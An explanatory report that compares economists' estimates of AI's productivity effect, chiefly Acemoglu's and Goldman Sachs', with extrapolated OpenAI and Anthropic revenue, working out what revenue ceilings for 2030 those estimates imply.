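# What economists' estimates of AI productivity imply for AI lab revenue by 2030

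## How a productivity estimate can limit AI revenue

OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude) sell access to large AI models, by subscription or by amount of use. Their combined revenue has at least roughly tripled each year, and if that trend continued, it would reach several trillion dollars a year by 2030. Economists have separately estimated how much AI will raise productivity, meaning how much an economy produces from the same people and machines. Their estimates range from under 1% over ten years (the economist Daron Acemoglu) through 7% of world GDP (Goldman Sachs) to growth above 20% a year (GATE, a model built by the research group Epoch AI).

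A productivity estimate can limit forecasts of AI revenue, with one important exception, when AI does a job outright instead of helping a person do it. Businesses buy AI because it saves or earns them money, so the total they will pay should depend on what AI adds to their output. Outside that exception, a low productivity estimate should rule out the highest revenue forecasts, and revenue above the limit would be evidence against the estimate.

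### The revenue trend

Public figures for the labs' sales are usually run rates, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, an Epoch AI newsletter, put the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August 2026. If the run rate tripled every year from there, this report calculates that it would reach $315 billion in August 2027, $945 billion in 2028, $2.8 trillion in 2029 and about $8.5 trillion in August 2030. The 2030 figure would equal about 6% of that year's world GDP, which Martens (2024) put at about $143 trillion by extending International Monetary Fund forecasts in *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth*, a working paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel.

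You and Bye extrapolate continued tripling to argue that either growth slows within about six years or AI reshapes the whole economy. They call the extrapolation very naive and do not offer it as a forecast. The 2030 figure also depends heavily on the growth rate. It is $1.7 trillion if revenue doubles each year, and about $530 billion if it grows by 50% a year (own calculation). Investors seem to have expected something closer to the low end. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, estimated before Anthropic went public that the company would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030 to justify its $965 billion valuation. That is less than a tenth of what tripling would bring Anthropic alone.

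Revenue news since August is mixed. OpenAI's run rate was roughly $50 billion at the end of November 2026, about the same as two months earlier and some 20% below the company's own target (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). It had grown 50% between the second and third quarters (Landymore 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). Anthropic's sales rose 47% in the third quarter, to $17 billion, after rising 144% in the second, according to a company filing reported by Nolan (2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Tripling in a year takes growth of about 32% a quarter. Anthropic was slowing but still ahead of that trend, while OpenAI had stopped growing. Two flat months are limited evidence, but they fall in exactly the period when the extrapolation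 requires steep growth.

A run rate is an informal measure, and a company can base one on a single good month, or even a day, scaled up to a year. Actual sales in the third quarter were $10 billion for OpenAI (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*) and $17 billion for Anthropic. Multiplied by four, the total is $108 billion a year, close enough to Epoch AI's figure for August to give some reassurance.

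OpenAI and Anthropic also count revenue differently. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the cloud provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI, on certain partner sales, records only its own share. The $70 billion run rate that news outlets reported for OpenAI in September was an attempt to restate its sales by Anthropic's method. By OpenAI's own method, the figure was $50 billion. Adding Anthropic's third-quarter sales, annualised to $68 billion, gives a combined total of $138 billion or $118 billion (own calculation). The gap hardly matters for the extrapolation, since it equals less than two months of growth if revenue triples each year. The higher figure is better for a comparison with productivity, because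 the customer paid the full $100 regardless of how the companies recorded it.

### Revenue, value added and GDP

GDP is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. To avoid double counting, statisticians add up each firm's value added, which is its sales minus what it bought from other firms. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the output obtained from a given amount of labour and capital, so it rises when the same workers and machines produce more. Revenue is everything a firm's customers pay it.

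It follows that a lab's revenue is not its contribution to GDP. Suppose a lab sells $100 of AI and pays $60 of that to a cloud provider. Its value added is $40, and the $60 appears in the cloud provider's accounts. If the buyer is a law firm, the $100 is itself a bought-in input, and GDP rises only if the firm's clients end up with more or better legal work. The payments to suppliers are large in practice. Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter were $17.5 billion, more than its revenue, and Nolan attributes the return to an operating loss mainly to expensive computing capacity. (Part of those expenses is staff pay, which does count as Anthropic's value added.)

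AI spending can also displace other spending. A company that cancels an $80 software licence and spends $100 on AI adds $100 to AI revenue but only $20 to its total spending. So $1 trillion of AI revenue could accompany a GDP increase well above or well below $1 trillion. You and Bye consider the exact relation outside the scope of their piece, and say only that a new industry earning more than $10 trillion a year would have a dramatic effect on the world.

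### The argument, and a $100 task

The reasoning that turns a productivity estimate into a limit on revenue has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Customers pay no more for AI than it is worth to them.
2. What AI is worth to them shows up in the economy as a productivity gain, meaning the extra output or saved cost that AI brings in a year.
3. Therefore AI revenue in a year cannot exceed that year's productivity gain.

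If this reasoning were sound, the revenue ceiling would be easy to compute. Each 1% productivity gain in a $143 trillion world economy would allow AI sellers up to $1.43 trillion in revenue, so the $8.5 trillion trend would need a gain of about 6%. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, applied the same reasoning optimistically, arguing that AI would be worth trillions of dollars and justify huge investment if it significantly raised net productivity across the economy.

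The first premise is mostly right, but the second has a problem that a single task can illustrate. An employer pays a person $100 in wages to do the task.

Suppose first that AI helps the person finish in 27% less time. The wage cost falls to $73, and the employer would pay at most the $27 it saves for the help. That saving is also the economy's gain before subtracting the cost of running the AI, so in this case the productivity gain does limit AI revenue.

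Now suppose that AI does the whole task and the employer pays the seller $73 for it. The employer is again $27 better off. If the $73 covers the real cost of providing the AI (chips, electricity, the lab's staff) and the worker finds another job worth $100, the economy gains $100 of other work and uses up $73 of resources, a net gain of $27. The seller's revenue is 2.7 times that gain. It is rational for the employer to pay more than the gain because the alternative is a $100 wage, whereas economists measure the gain after subtracting what the AI costs.

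In general, let *W* be the replaced wage bill, meaning what employers would have paid people for work that AI now does, and let *s* be the net saving rate, the fraction of that bill that employers save after paying for AI. Then

gain = *sW*, revenue = (1 − *s*)*W*, and revenue ÷ gain = (1 − *s*) ÷ *s*.

Revenue exceeds the gain when *s* is below one half. The table shows an example for a productivity gain of $1 trillion a year (own calculation).

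| Net saving rate | Replaced wage bill | AI revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 trillion | $9 trillion |
| 27% | $3.7 trillion | $2.7 trillion |
| 50% | $2 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 75% | $1.3 trillion | $0.33 trillion |
| 90% | $1.1 trillion | $0.11 trillion |

The same gain of $1 trillion is compatible with revenue of $110 billion or $9 trillion, so the revenue implied by an economist's low estimate depends on why the estimate is low. If it is low because AI can do only a small share of the economy's work, *W* is small and so is revenue. But revenue can still be very large if the estimate is low because AI is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces.

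The formula assumes that the price of AI equals the cost of supplying it. If running the model cost $3 and the other $70 of the price were profit, the employer would still save just $27, but the economy would have freed $97 of resources, and the $73 of revenue would be less than the gain. Labs are currently closer to the formula's assumption because their costs consume most or all of their revenue, though much of that spending goes on developing future models and would not recur for each task. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) instead assumes that, in the long run, sellers of closed models charge a lasting markup over the cost of running them. It presents this as a bet on a mature, concentrated market, not a description of labs' current finances.

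A firmer limit in either case is that revenue from replacing work cannot exceed *W*, because no employer will knowingly pay more for AI than the wages it stops paying. This limit also applies to the first version of the task, where those wages are $27. It does not apply to work that no one would have been paid to do. For example, a small firm may have AI write software that it would never have hired a programmer for, so no wage is replaced. The value of such new work belongs in the productivity gain, but only an estimate that allows for new tasks will include it.

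### Revenue outside both limits

Some of the labs' income has little to do with employers' costs. When a household pays for ChatGPT to plan holidays, the household benefits but no firm becomes more productive. GDP mostly leaves out consumer surplus, which is the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they did pay.

Advertising is another such source. Advertisers pay to reach ChatGPT's users, often with money they would otherwise have spent on search engines or television. The business is still small. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualized revenue at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday spike, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

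Customers may also buy AI as a trial, before anyone knows whether it is worth its price. A start-up can do this for years with its investors' money, and an established firm may do it for fear of being left behind. Martens describes this fear among the big technology companies, none of which wants to be the first to cut AI investment, and there is no obvious reason their customers would not share it. Trial spending breaks the first premise, because customers pay for a gain that has not arrived and may never arrive. It cannot last indefinitely, but 2030 is close enough that it could still account for some of that year's revenue.

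These exceptions look secondary for Anthropic, at least, because PitchBook attributed about 80% of the company's revenue to business customers. That figure includes any customers still looking for a saving, as well as those who have found one.

### The capture share

Buyers seldom pay the full value of what they buy, so a productivity estimate alone gives only a ceiling on AI revenue. Estimating the revenue itself requires assuming a capture share, which is the share of AI's economic benefit that sellers receive as revenue. Two published conversions show how much the result depends on this assumption.

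The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt assumed in 2025 that AI's effect on GDP is about ten times AI revenue, a capture share of 10%. He reasoned that AI companies collect only a fraction of the value they create, though he acknowledged that some of their revenue displaces other firms' revenue. A fifth of US GDP is roughly $6 trillion, so an effect of that size would correspond to $600 billion of US revenue. Revenue that started at about $10 billion in 2025 and tripled every year would reach $600 billion in 2029. Greenblatt was unsure of the ratio and thought three or five also defensible. At three, the same GDP effect would correspond to $2 trillion of revenue.

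His ratio of ten can also be applied to later revenue. The labs' run rate was $105 billion in August 2026. If half of that came from the United States, as he assumed for 2025, the implied effect is $525 billion, or about 1.75% of US GDP (own calculation). An effect that large should become hard to miss. In April 2026, when the labs' revenue was perhaps half as high, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) wrote in *What is Generative AI Worth?* that the effects of generative AI were not yet fully reflected in GDP and productivity statistics. This is weak evidence because statistics lag, but it slightly favours a ratio below ten for GDP as officially measured.

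Martens worked backwards from $1 trillion of AI investment to the size of economy needed to repay it. He supposed that digital firms make up 10% of GDP and that their AI raises productivity by 3% in the other 90%, which adds 2.7% to GDP. If the digital firms keep the entire gain, they need an economy of $37 trillion to break even, since 2.7% of $37 trillion is $1 trillion. If they keep half, which he thought more realistic, they need about $74 trillion (the paper gives $72 trillion), nearly the entire GDP of the advanced economies, which was $75 trillion at the time. This calculation assumes the investment must be repaid within one year. That is strict, because a lasting rise in productivity would keep producing returns, but Martens also cites an estimate that AI hardware loses its value in under nine months.

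A 2.7% gain in the advanced economies is worth about $2 trillion a year. Sellers would receive $1 trillion to $2 trillion of that under Martens's range and $200 billion under Greenblatt's ratio (own calculation). Neither Martens nor Greenblatt derives the sellers' share from data, and both assume it cannot exceed 100%. In the replacement version of the $100 task, however, the share is 270%, because most of what the seller receives used to be paid as wages.

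The best-known measurement for earlier technologies is much lower than either. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) summarises the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators in the American economy after the Second World War captured about 2.2% of the total benefit of their innovations. They got 7% in the first year, then lost a fifth of their extra profit each year as imitators and better products arrived. The 2.2% includes only profit above the normal return on investment, so it is not a suitable capture share for AI revenue. Revenue also has to cover wages, electricity, chips and that normal return, so a lab could take in trillions without earning any extra profit.

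Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimate is more useful for forecasting revenue, at least from consumers. They asked representative samples of American adults whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in return for a sum drawn at random between $1 and $500. In March 2026 the average user wanted $124.50. Across 115 million users and twelve months, that is a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year. They put worldwide consumer revenue at $14.2 billion for 2025. Even if all of that revenue came from Americans, sellers would have received at most 8% of the combined consumer surplus and revenue (own calculation). Slides by Collis put the split for 2024 at about 93% for consumers and 7% for sellers.

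These shares are less reliable than they appear. The median user wanted only about $11, while 12% refused even $500, so a minority with very high valuations accounts for most of the surplus. The revenue figure rests on a Gartner forecast from July 2025. The result is presented as consistent with Nordhaus's, but he measured profit rather than revenue. A household with a free chatbot is also a poor guide to a bank that pays for every use, because the bank knows what its staff cost and the seller knows roughly. Nguyen reports in *What is generative AI worth?*, the web page that tracks the estimate, that valuations per user dipped slightly between March and July 2026, although growth in users raised the total to $183 billion.

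OpenAI and Anthropic get only part of the sellers' share. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) separates the fraction of customers' AI spending that reaches the companies that make models from the fraction of those companies' receipts that goes to these two. You and Bye cite an estimate of nearly $200 billion a year for the whole generative AI market in August 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined $105 billion is a little over half of that.

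Competition can also lower the capture share by pushing prices down. A price cut raises *s* in the formula, so the customer keeps more of each replaced wage and the seller must replace more work to earn the same revenue. Anthropic told investors that lower prices and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion because customers' usage grew so much.

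## Acemoglu's estimate of under one percent in ten years

The lowest of the three estimates comes from a Nobel laureate at MIT. Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, put AI's effect on total factor productivity in the United States at no more than 0.66% over ten years. (Articles about him often give 0.71%, the figure from a 2024 draft.)

### The task model and Hulten's theorem

Acemoglu treats the economy as a long list of tasks. AI can make a task cheaper by doing it outright or by speeding up the person who does it. To estimate the effect on the whole economy, he uses a version of a theorem Charles Hulten published in 1978. Under this theorem, when an activity becomes slightly cheaper, economy-wide total factor productivity (TFP) rises by the percentage saved multiplied by the activity's share of GDP. If road haulage is 5% of GDP and its costs fall by 10%, TFP rises by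 0.5%.

The theorem holds only for small changes and assumes a fixed list of tasks. If a task became ten times cheaper, firms would probably do much more of it and reorganise other work around it, and simple multiplication would leave out most of that effect.

Acemoglu needs four inputs:

1. **Exposed tasks, 20%.** Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI and colleagues (2023) went through official descriptions of American occupations and judged, task by task, whether a language model could cut the time needed by at least half. Acemoglu weighted their ratings by wages.
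2. **Exposed tasks that are profitable to hand to AI, 23%.** Maja Svanberg and colleagues (2024) compared the cost of computer-vision systems with the wages of people who do visual checks at work. Automation was worth its cost for 23% of those wages. Acemoglu took this as the share of all exposed tasks that firms would profitably hand over within ten years.
3. **Saving in labour costs, 27%.** This is the average of two experiments. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) gave professionals short writing assignments, and those with ChatGPT finished in 40% less time. Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors (2023) found that customer-support staff with an AI assistant resolved 14% more problems per hour.
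4. **Labour's share of costs in the exposed work, 53.5%.** AI saves only on labour here, so a 27% saving on wages is a 14.4% saving on total costs.

The first two give 4.6% of tasks, and 4.6% times 14.4% is 0.66%. Spread over ten years, that is less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

Acemoglu thinks even this is probably too high, because both experiments used tasks that are easy to learn and where success is easy to judge. He assumes smaller savings for harder tasks, which lowers the total to 0.53%. Including a third early experiment, in which programmers using GitHub's Copilot finished an assignment 56% faster, would instead raise the average saving to about 37% and the gain to 0.9% (own calculation).

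Acemoglu's GDP estimates, from 0.93% to 1.56%, are higher than his TFP estimate because firms would respond to AI by investing more. Firms would have to pay for that extra investment, which means it adds little to what customers could spend on AI, so the TFP estimate is the better basis for a revenue ceiling.

### The revenue ceilings

American GDP is about $31 trillion, so a gain of 0.66% is worth about $0.2 trillion a year. Wages for the affected tasks total about $0.76 trillion. How much of this could go to AI sellers depends partly on whether the 27% saving is calculated before or after paying for the AI.

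Noy and Zhang timed people, and Brynjolfsson and co-authors counted resolved problems, but neither team subtracted the price of the software from the saving. Hulten's theorem requires the saving after all costs, so Acemoglu's 0.66% is the gain from AI that costs nothing to run. The saving before subtracting the software's price is still the right one for a revenue ceiling, so if AI only assists people, the American ceiling is $0.2 trillion.

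The ceiling on revenue is higher if AI does the tasks outright. In Acemoglu's model, the saving from automation is the worker's cost minus the machine's cost, so it already subtracts what the buyer pays for AI. If that saving were 27%, sellers would receive the other 73% of the wage bill, or $0.56 trillion. But nobody measured a 27% saving from automation, because the people in both experiments still did the work themselves. If the saving were smaller, revenue could approach the full wage bill of $0.76 trillion.

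The table extends these ceilings to a world GDP of about $117 trillion and shows when the labs' combined run rate, $105 billion in August 2026, would pass each one if it tripled every year (own calculation).

| | United States | World | Tripling trend passes the world ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assists | $0.2 trillion | $0.8 trillion | June 2028 |
| AI replaces, 27% net saving | $0.56 trillion | $2.1 trillion | Spring 2029 |
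| Whole replaced wage bill | $0.76 trillion | $2.9 trillion | August 2029 |

The figures in the world column are probably too high, because they apply America's mix of tasks to every country, and poorer countries have less of the office work that AI affects. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) summarises an International Monetary Fund study of Europe in which Luxembourg could gain more than four times as much as Romania.

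The dates are also generous, because the full gain arrives only around 2034. If it builds up evenly from 2024, the trend would cross the assistance ceiling in mid-2027 and the replacement ceiling around August 2028. By around August 2030, about two-thirds of the gain would be in place. In the $143 trillion world economy expected for 2030, the two ceilings would then be about $0.6 trillion and $1.7 trillion (own calculation). Revenue that tripled every year would reach $8.5 trillion by then, which is impossible on Acemoglu's numbers. Revenue that doubled every year would be right at the replacement ceiling, and revenue that grew by 50% a year would be below both.

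Even today's revenue is hard to reconcile with the assistance version. About a quarter of the ten years had passed by August 2026, so if the savings grew evenly, AI would have been saving customers worldwide about $0.2 trillion a year. You and Bye cite an estimate that puts the whole generative AI market at about that size, which means customers would already have been paying nearly everything AI saved them. Acemoglu's estimate could still be right, because some customers are households, some are experimenting, and some are replacing work. But the comparison suggests that at least one of those exceptions is already large, or that 0.66% is too low.

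### How well the inputs have aged

The experiments behind the 27% used systems from 2022 or earlier. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), an experiment with translators, indicates how much that matters. The largest model it tested was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now long out of date. A model the size of the one in the customer-support study would deliver 54.9% of the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and one the size of Noy and Zhang's would deliver 72.8%. If the same ratios hold for other tasks, which is a strong assumption, the average saving rises from 27% to about 40% and the TFP gain to 1.0% (own calculation).

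A follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), covers consulting, data analysis and management. It assumes that the time per task falls by 8% a year as models improve, and estimates an average productivity boost of 175% for the decade. Someone who gets 2.75 times as much done per hour needs 64% less time per task. Replacing 27% with 64% in Acemoglu's formula gives 1.6% (own calculation).

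That is still small, and better models alone cannot make it much bigger. If AI cut the labour cost of 4.6% of tasks to zero, the formula would give a gain of only 2.5%, unless firms responded by doing far more of the work that had become cheaper. This limit is a reason to be careful with Adhikari (2026), in *AI Economics*, who attributes most of the disagreement between estimates to how much AI speeds up work. In laboratory experiments, AI makes people 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast, whereas Anthropic's usage data imply 9 to 12 times, and Adhikari gets 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year from the higher figures. Usage data overrepresent tasks that AI does well, because people choose when to use it. And no speedup could produce that much growth over ten years from a fixed amount of work in 4.6% of tasks.

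The estimate depends mainly on the 4.6%, and the weaker of that figure's two components is the 23%. Svanberg and colleagues studied vision systems that a firm has to build or adapt for one job, such as checking ingredients in a bakery. Few firms have enough of any one job to justify the expense. A language model comes ready-made and the same subscription serves hundreds of tasks, although fitting it into a firm's systems and checking its work can still be expensive. If every exposed task were profitable to hand over to AI, the gain would be 2.9% instead of 0.66%, with the other inputs unchanged (own calculation).

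Acemoglu also leaves out two channels that could matter more than any of these inputs. One is new tasks, meaning work that AI makes possible for the first time. In an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, he called new tasks the real route to AI that complements people. In his paper, he writes that some new tasks may be harmful, such as designing algorithms for online manipulation. That hardly matters for revenue, since sellers are paid for harmful work too.

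The other omission is faster science. In 2024, Acemoglu judged that large effects from AI-driven discovery were unlikely within ten years, which now looks like one of the riskier judgements in the paper. It is less clear whether discoveries made in the next few years could affect output by 2030, because a new drug or material takes years to reach the market. The AI labs could earn money from research customers well before those products go on sale.

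### Acemoglu's reasons, and his view in 2026

Acemoglu's low inputs reflect his view of which work AI can learn. Preparing a tax return has a right answer and a known way to reach it. Diagnosing a persistent cough depends on the patient's circumstances, and the doctor may never find out whether the diagnosis was correct. Acemoglu argues that without a clear measure of success, AI can learn to imitate the average practitioner but not to do better. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) contrasts this with the view of the economist Anton Korinek, who thinks that difficulty rises gradually from task to task and that models can handle harder tasks as developers give them more computing power and data. On Korinek's view, the share of tasks that Acemoglu puts at 4.6% will keep growing.

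In Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), recorded in July, Acemoglu agreed that models had advanced faster than he expected when he wrote the paper. But he said the applications that ordinary firms need to use them had developed "pretty sluggishly", so he would revise his numbers up "a little bit, but not radically". He would change his mind more if AI agents made it easy to build software that small and medium-sized firms could buy off the shelf. He called that "a game-changer" and thought it possible within two or three years.

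His numbers have barely changed since. A month earlier, Lichtenberg reported that he expected a TFP gain of about 0.55%, with about 5% of tasks profitably automated in the near term. Acemoglu said very large gains from automation would need "something close to AGI", meaning AI that can do most of what people can. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) includes an October exchange in which Acemoglu called current models impressive and AI potentially transformative, but worried that the labs were building a "distorted intelligence" that becomes more likely to malfunction as people demand more of it. If he is right about that, firms will be slow to hand over work where mistakes are expensive. The economist Joshua Gans replied that a system can be both distorted and superintelligent. This seems correct, and it means that brittleness doesn't prove AI's abilities will stay limited.

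In July, Acemoglu also gave a probability of roughly 30%, which he admitted was made up, that competitors will copy the leading models so easily that the profits go to chip makers or to the firms that build applications. The labs could then get only a small part of a large productivity gain.

### The same method with other inputs

Other economists have used Acemoglu's formula, or something close to it, and nearly all get a larger gain. Cunningham's collection includes estimates from the OECD, from Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, from Antonin Bergeaud and co-authors for the European Central Bank, and from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. The last column shows each gain after ten years applied to today's world GDP, assuming that AI only assists (own calculation).

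| Estimate | Main differences from Acemoglu | Extra productivity growth a year | World revenue ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (US) | | 0.07 points | $0.8 trillion |
| Penn Wharton (US) | 40% of GDP exposed; savings rise from 25% to 40% | 0.15 points | $1.8 trillion |
| Bergeaud and co-authors (euro area) | New exposure ratings for 16,937 tasks, made with GPT-4 | 0.29 points | $3.4 trillion |
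| OECD (US) | 30% saving; cheaper output in one industry lowers costs in others | 0.25 to 0.6 points | $2.9 to $7.0 trillion |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% exposed; 50% of that profitable; 40% saving | 0.68 points | $8.0 trillion |

The tenfold gap between the top and bottom rows comes mostly from the number of tasks. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, a web page from Acemoglu's research centre, compares the inputs. Aghion and Bunel's exposed share is 3 times Acemoglu's and their profitable share is 2.2 times his, but their saving per task is only 1.5 times his. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, uses inputs close to Acemoglu's for the mildest of its three scenarios.

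Aghion and Bunel also estimated AI's effect by comparing it with past technologies, which requires no task data. If AI matches the American digital boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, productivity growth rises by 0.8 points a year, and if it matches electrification in 1920s Europe, by 1.3 points. Neither comparison is strong evidence, because the choice of precedent determines the result. But they show that 0.07 points a year would be modest for a technology that many economists rank with electricity.

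The spread matters more for revenue than any single row. With Aghion and Bunel's inputs, the ceiling nearly reaches the $8.5 trillion trend figure for 2030, although their gain would not be complete until about 2034. An economist can therefore accept Acemoglu's whole method without ruling out several trillion dollars of AI revenue in the early 2030s.

### What high revenue would refute

Productivity statistics don't yet show which inputs are right. Syverson (2026) puts American productivity growth at about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, faster than in the 2010s. If AI accounted for even 0.2 percentage points of that, Acemoglu's estimate would be too low. But the acceleration began when AI investment was still tiny, and it coincided with a burst of new businesses and job changes after the pandemic, so Syverson doubts that AI was the sole initial cause. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*,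 Imas interprets the upward revision of the data in early 2026 as a sign that AI gains are arriving. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) say the pickup probably has older causes. The timing supports their view for the first years of the acceleration, but much less clearly for the latest ones.

Revenue figures arrive sooner, and they would be a good test if firms bought AI only once it was profitable to use, but firms may buy it earlier. Carollo and colleagues find that the companies producing AI models have grown extremely fast, while most firms use AI little or not at all and the effect on aggregate productivity looks small. We would expect this pattern if a minority of heavy users were buying AI ahead of the benefits. Acemoglu points out that the productivity boom of the late 1990s followed some twenty years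 of investment in computers. Computer sellers earned a great deal during those twenty years, and for most of that time an estimate of a small near-term productivity gain would have been right.

AI labs could also earn high revenue if AI replaces workers but saves employers very little. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that automation can be widespread and still add little to productivity if machines are only marginally cheaper than people, or if the cost of integrating them uses up the saving. If employers saved 5% after paying for AI and the national gain were still 0.66%, AI would be doing work that used to cost 13% of GDP, and American customers alone would be paying $3.9 trillion a year for it (own calculation). This would be consistent with Acemoglu's headline estimate, but AI would have to take over more work than his figure of 4.6% of tasks allows.

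Business spending on AI above about $3 trillion a year worldwide would exceed the entire wage bill for the tasks that Acemoglu expects AI to take over. That spending would be evidence against his 4.6% estimate only if it continued after the trials ended and came from customers who cut their wage bills by at least as much as they paid for the AI.

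## Goldman Sachs' estimate of seven percent of world GDP

In March 2023, the investment bank Goldman Sachs published *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues, 2023), which estimated that generative AI could eventually raise annual world GDP by 7%, or almost $7 trillion. That is about ten times Acemoglu's figure, but the bank expects most of the gain to come after 2030, and its forecast for 2030 is close to his.

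### From exposed jobs to seven percent

The calculation starts with O*NET, an American database of the tasks in more than 900 occupations. Hatzius and colleagues judged that AI could perform 13 of the database's 39 types of work activity, up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty. Completing a small firm's tax forms is level 4, and studying international tax law is level 6. They excluded jobs that people do mainly outdoors or with their hands. They estimated that AI could do some of the work in about two-thirds of occupations, and 25% to 50% of it in most of those. Weighted by employment, AI could do a quarter of all work in the United States and 18% worldwide.

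Hatzius and colleagues then assumed that AI would replace people in jobs where it could do at least half the work, which make up 7% of American employment. It would assist another 63% of workers and leave 30% unaffected. They also assumed that most displaced workers would find new jobs that were only slightly less productive. They added up the saved labour costs, the output from those new jobs and the higher output of workers assisted by AI, and got 1.5 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year for ten years, which would double the recent American rate.

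The boost would still be 1.2 points if AI displaced no workers, so most of it comes from AI helping people who keep their jobs. Productivity gains of that kind do limit revenue.

The evidence for this largest part of the estimate is also rather weak. Hatzius and colleagues based it on five studies, which estimated that adopting earlier kinds of AI raised firms' productivity growth by 1.7 to 6.8 points a year. But early adopters may have grown faster because they were better run, and none of the studies could cover generative AI as firms use it now. On the other hand, the cut-off at level 4 now looks too low. One of the bank's examples of a level 6 task is analysing the cost of medical care at all American hospitals, and current models can do much of that kind of work. If AI can handle level 6, the same method gives 2.9 points a year.

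The final step is the hardest to follow, because Hatzius and colleagues don't explain why their headline figure is only 7%. For the world as a whole, the boost is 1.4 points a year, which compounds to about 15% over ten years. In a later article, Goldman Sachs gives 15% as the most that AI could add to world GDP in the long run, with two reasons to expect less. The bank's forecasts already include some technological progress, so adding all of AI's effect would count part of it twice, and underlying productivity growth has been slowing.

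### The difference from Acemoglu

Goldman's economists attribute over 80% of the gap to two choices, according to *Goldman sees significant economic upside from AI adoption*. They expect AI to eventually automate 25% of tasks, compared with Acemoglu's 4.6%, and they include new tasks and the output of workers who move to other jobs. Changing only the task share to 25% in Acemoglu's formula raises his estimate from 0.66% to 3.6% (own calculation), about half of Goldman's 7%.

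Some of the remaining gap exists because the two figures measure different things. Acemoglu's measures TFP, whereas Goldman's measures output per worker, which also rises when firms buy more equipment. If investment adjusts fully and capital earns a third of income, a 7% rise in output per worker requires a TFP gain of only about 4.6% (own calculation). A revenue ceiling based on the full 7% is therefore generous, as one based on Acemoglu's GDP estimates would be.

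Acemoglu's figure is also for ten years, while Goldman's 25% has no set time frame. In an interview with Nathan and Grimberg (2024) for the Goldman report *Gen AI*, Acemoglu said he and Goldman's economists disagreed more about timing than about what the technology could ultimately do. The economists said they were "quite sympathetic" to his view that automating many exposed tasks may not be worth the cost within ten years.

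### The gain by 2030

Goldman's ten years of faster growth begin only once about half of businesses have adopted AI. The electric motor and the personal computer reached that point about twenty years after they were invented. In October 2023, the bank put dates on its forecast for the first time. *Goldman Lifts US, Global Long-Term Growth Forecasts on AI Boost* (Anstey, 2023) reported that the bank expected AI to add 0.1 points to American growth in 2027 and 0.4 points in 2034. It expected the gains to start a year later in the euro area and to be smaller in China.

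A straight line between those two figures gives 0.14 points in 2028, 0.19 in 2029 and 0.23 in 2030. Adding 2027 brings the cumulative gain to 0.66% by the end of 2030 (own calculation), the same as Acemoglu's TFP gain for a whole decade. Goldman's figures are for GDP, so Acemoglu's GDP estimates are the better comparison. If the gains in those estimates build up evenly, they imply 0.6% to 1.0% by 2030. Goldman's optimistic forecast and Acemoglu's sceptical one are therefore nearly the same for 2030.

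This path may understate AI's value to customers, because it shows only how much Goldman raised a forecast that already included some technological progress. In June 2024, Briggs estimated a higher gain of 6.1% of American GDP over the next decade. If that gain followed the same path, a third of it, or 2.0%, would be in place by 2030. The table applies each figure to the $143 trillion world economy expected for 2030 and assumes that AI only assists (own calculation).

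| Goldman estimate | Gain by 2030 | World revenue ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 path | 0.66% | $0.9 trillion |
| June 2024 estimate, same timing | 2.0% | $2.9 trillion |
| The full 7%, four years from now | 7% | $10 trillion |

Goldman expects other countries to lag behind the United States, and if they do, the first two ceilings are too high. Both are still far below the $8.5 trillion trend figure. Revenue that doubled each year would exceed the first ceiling but not the second.

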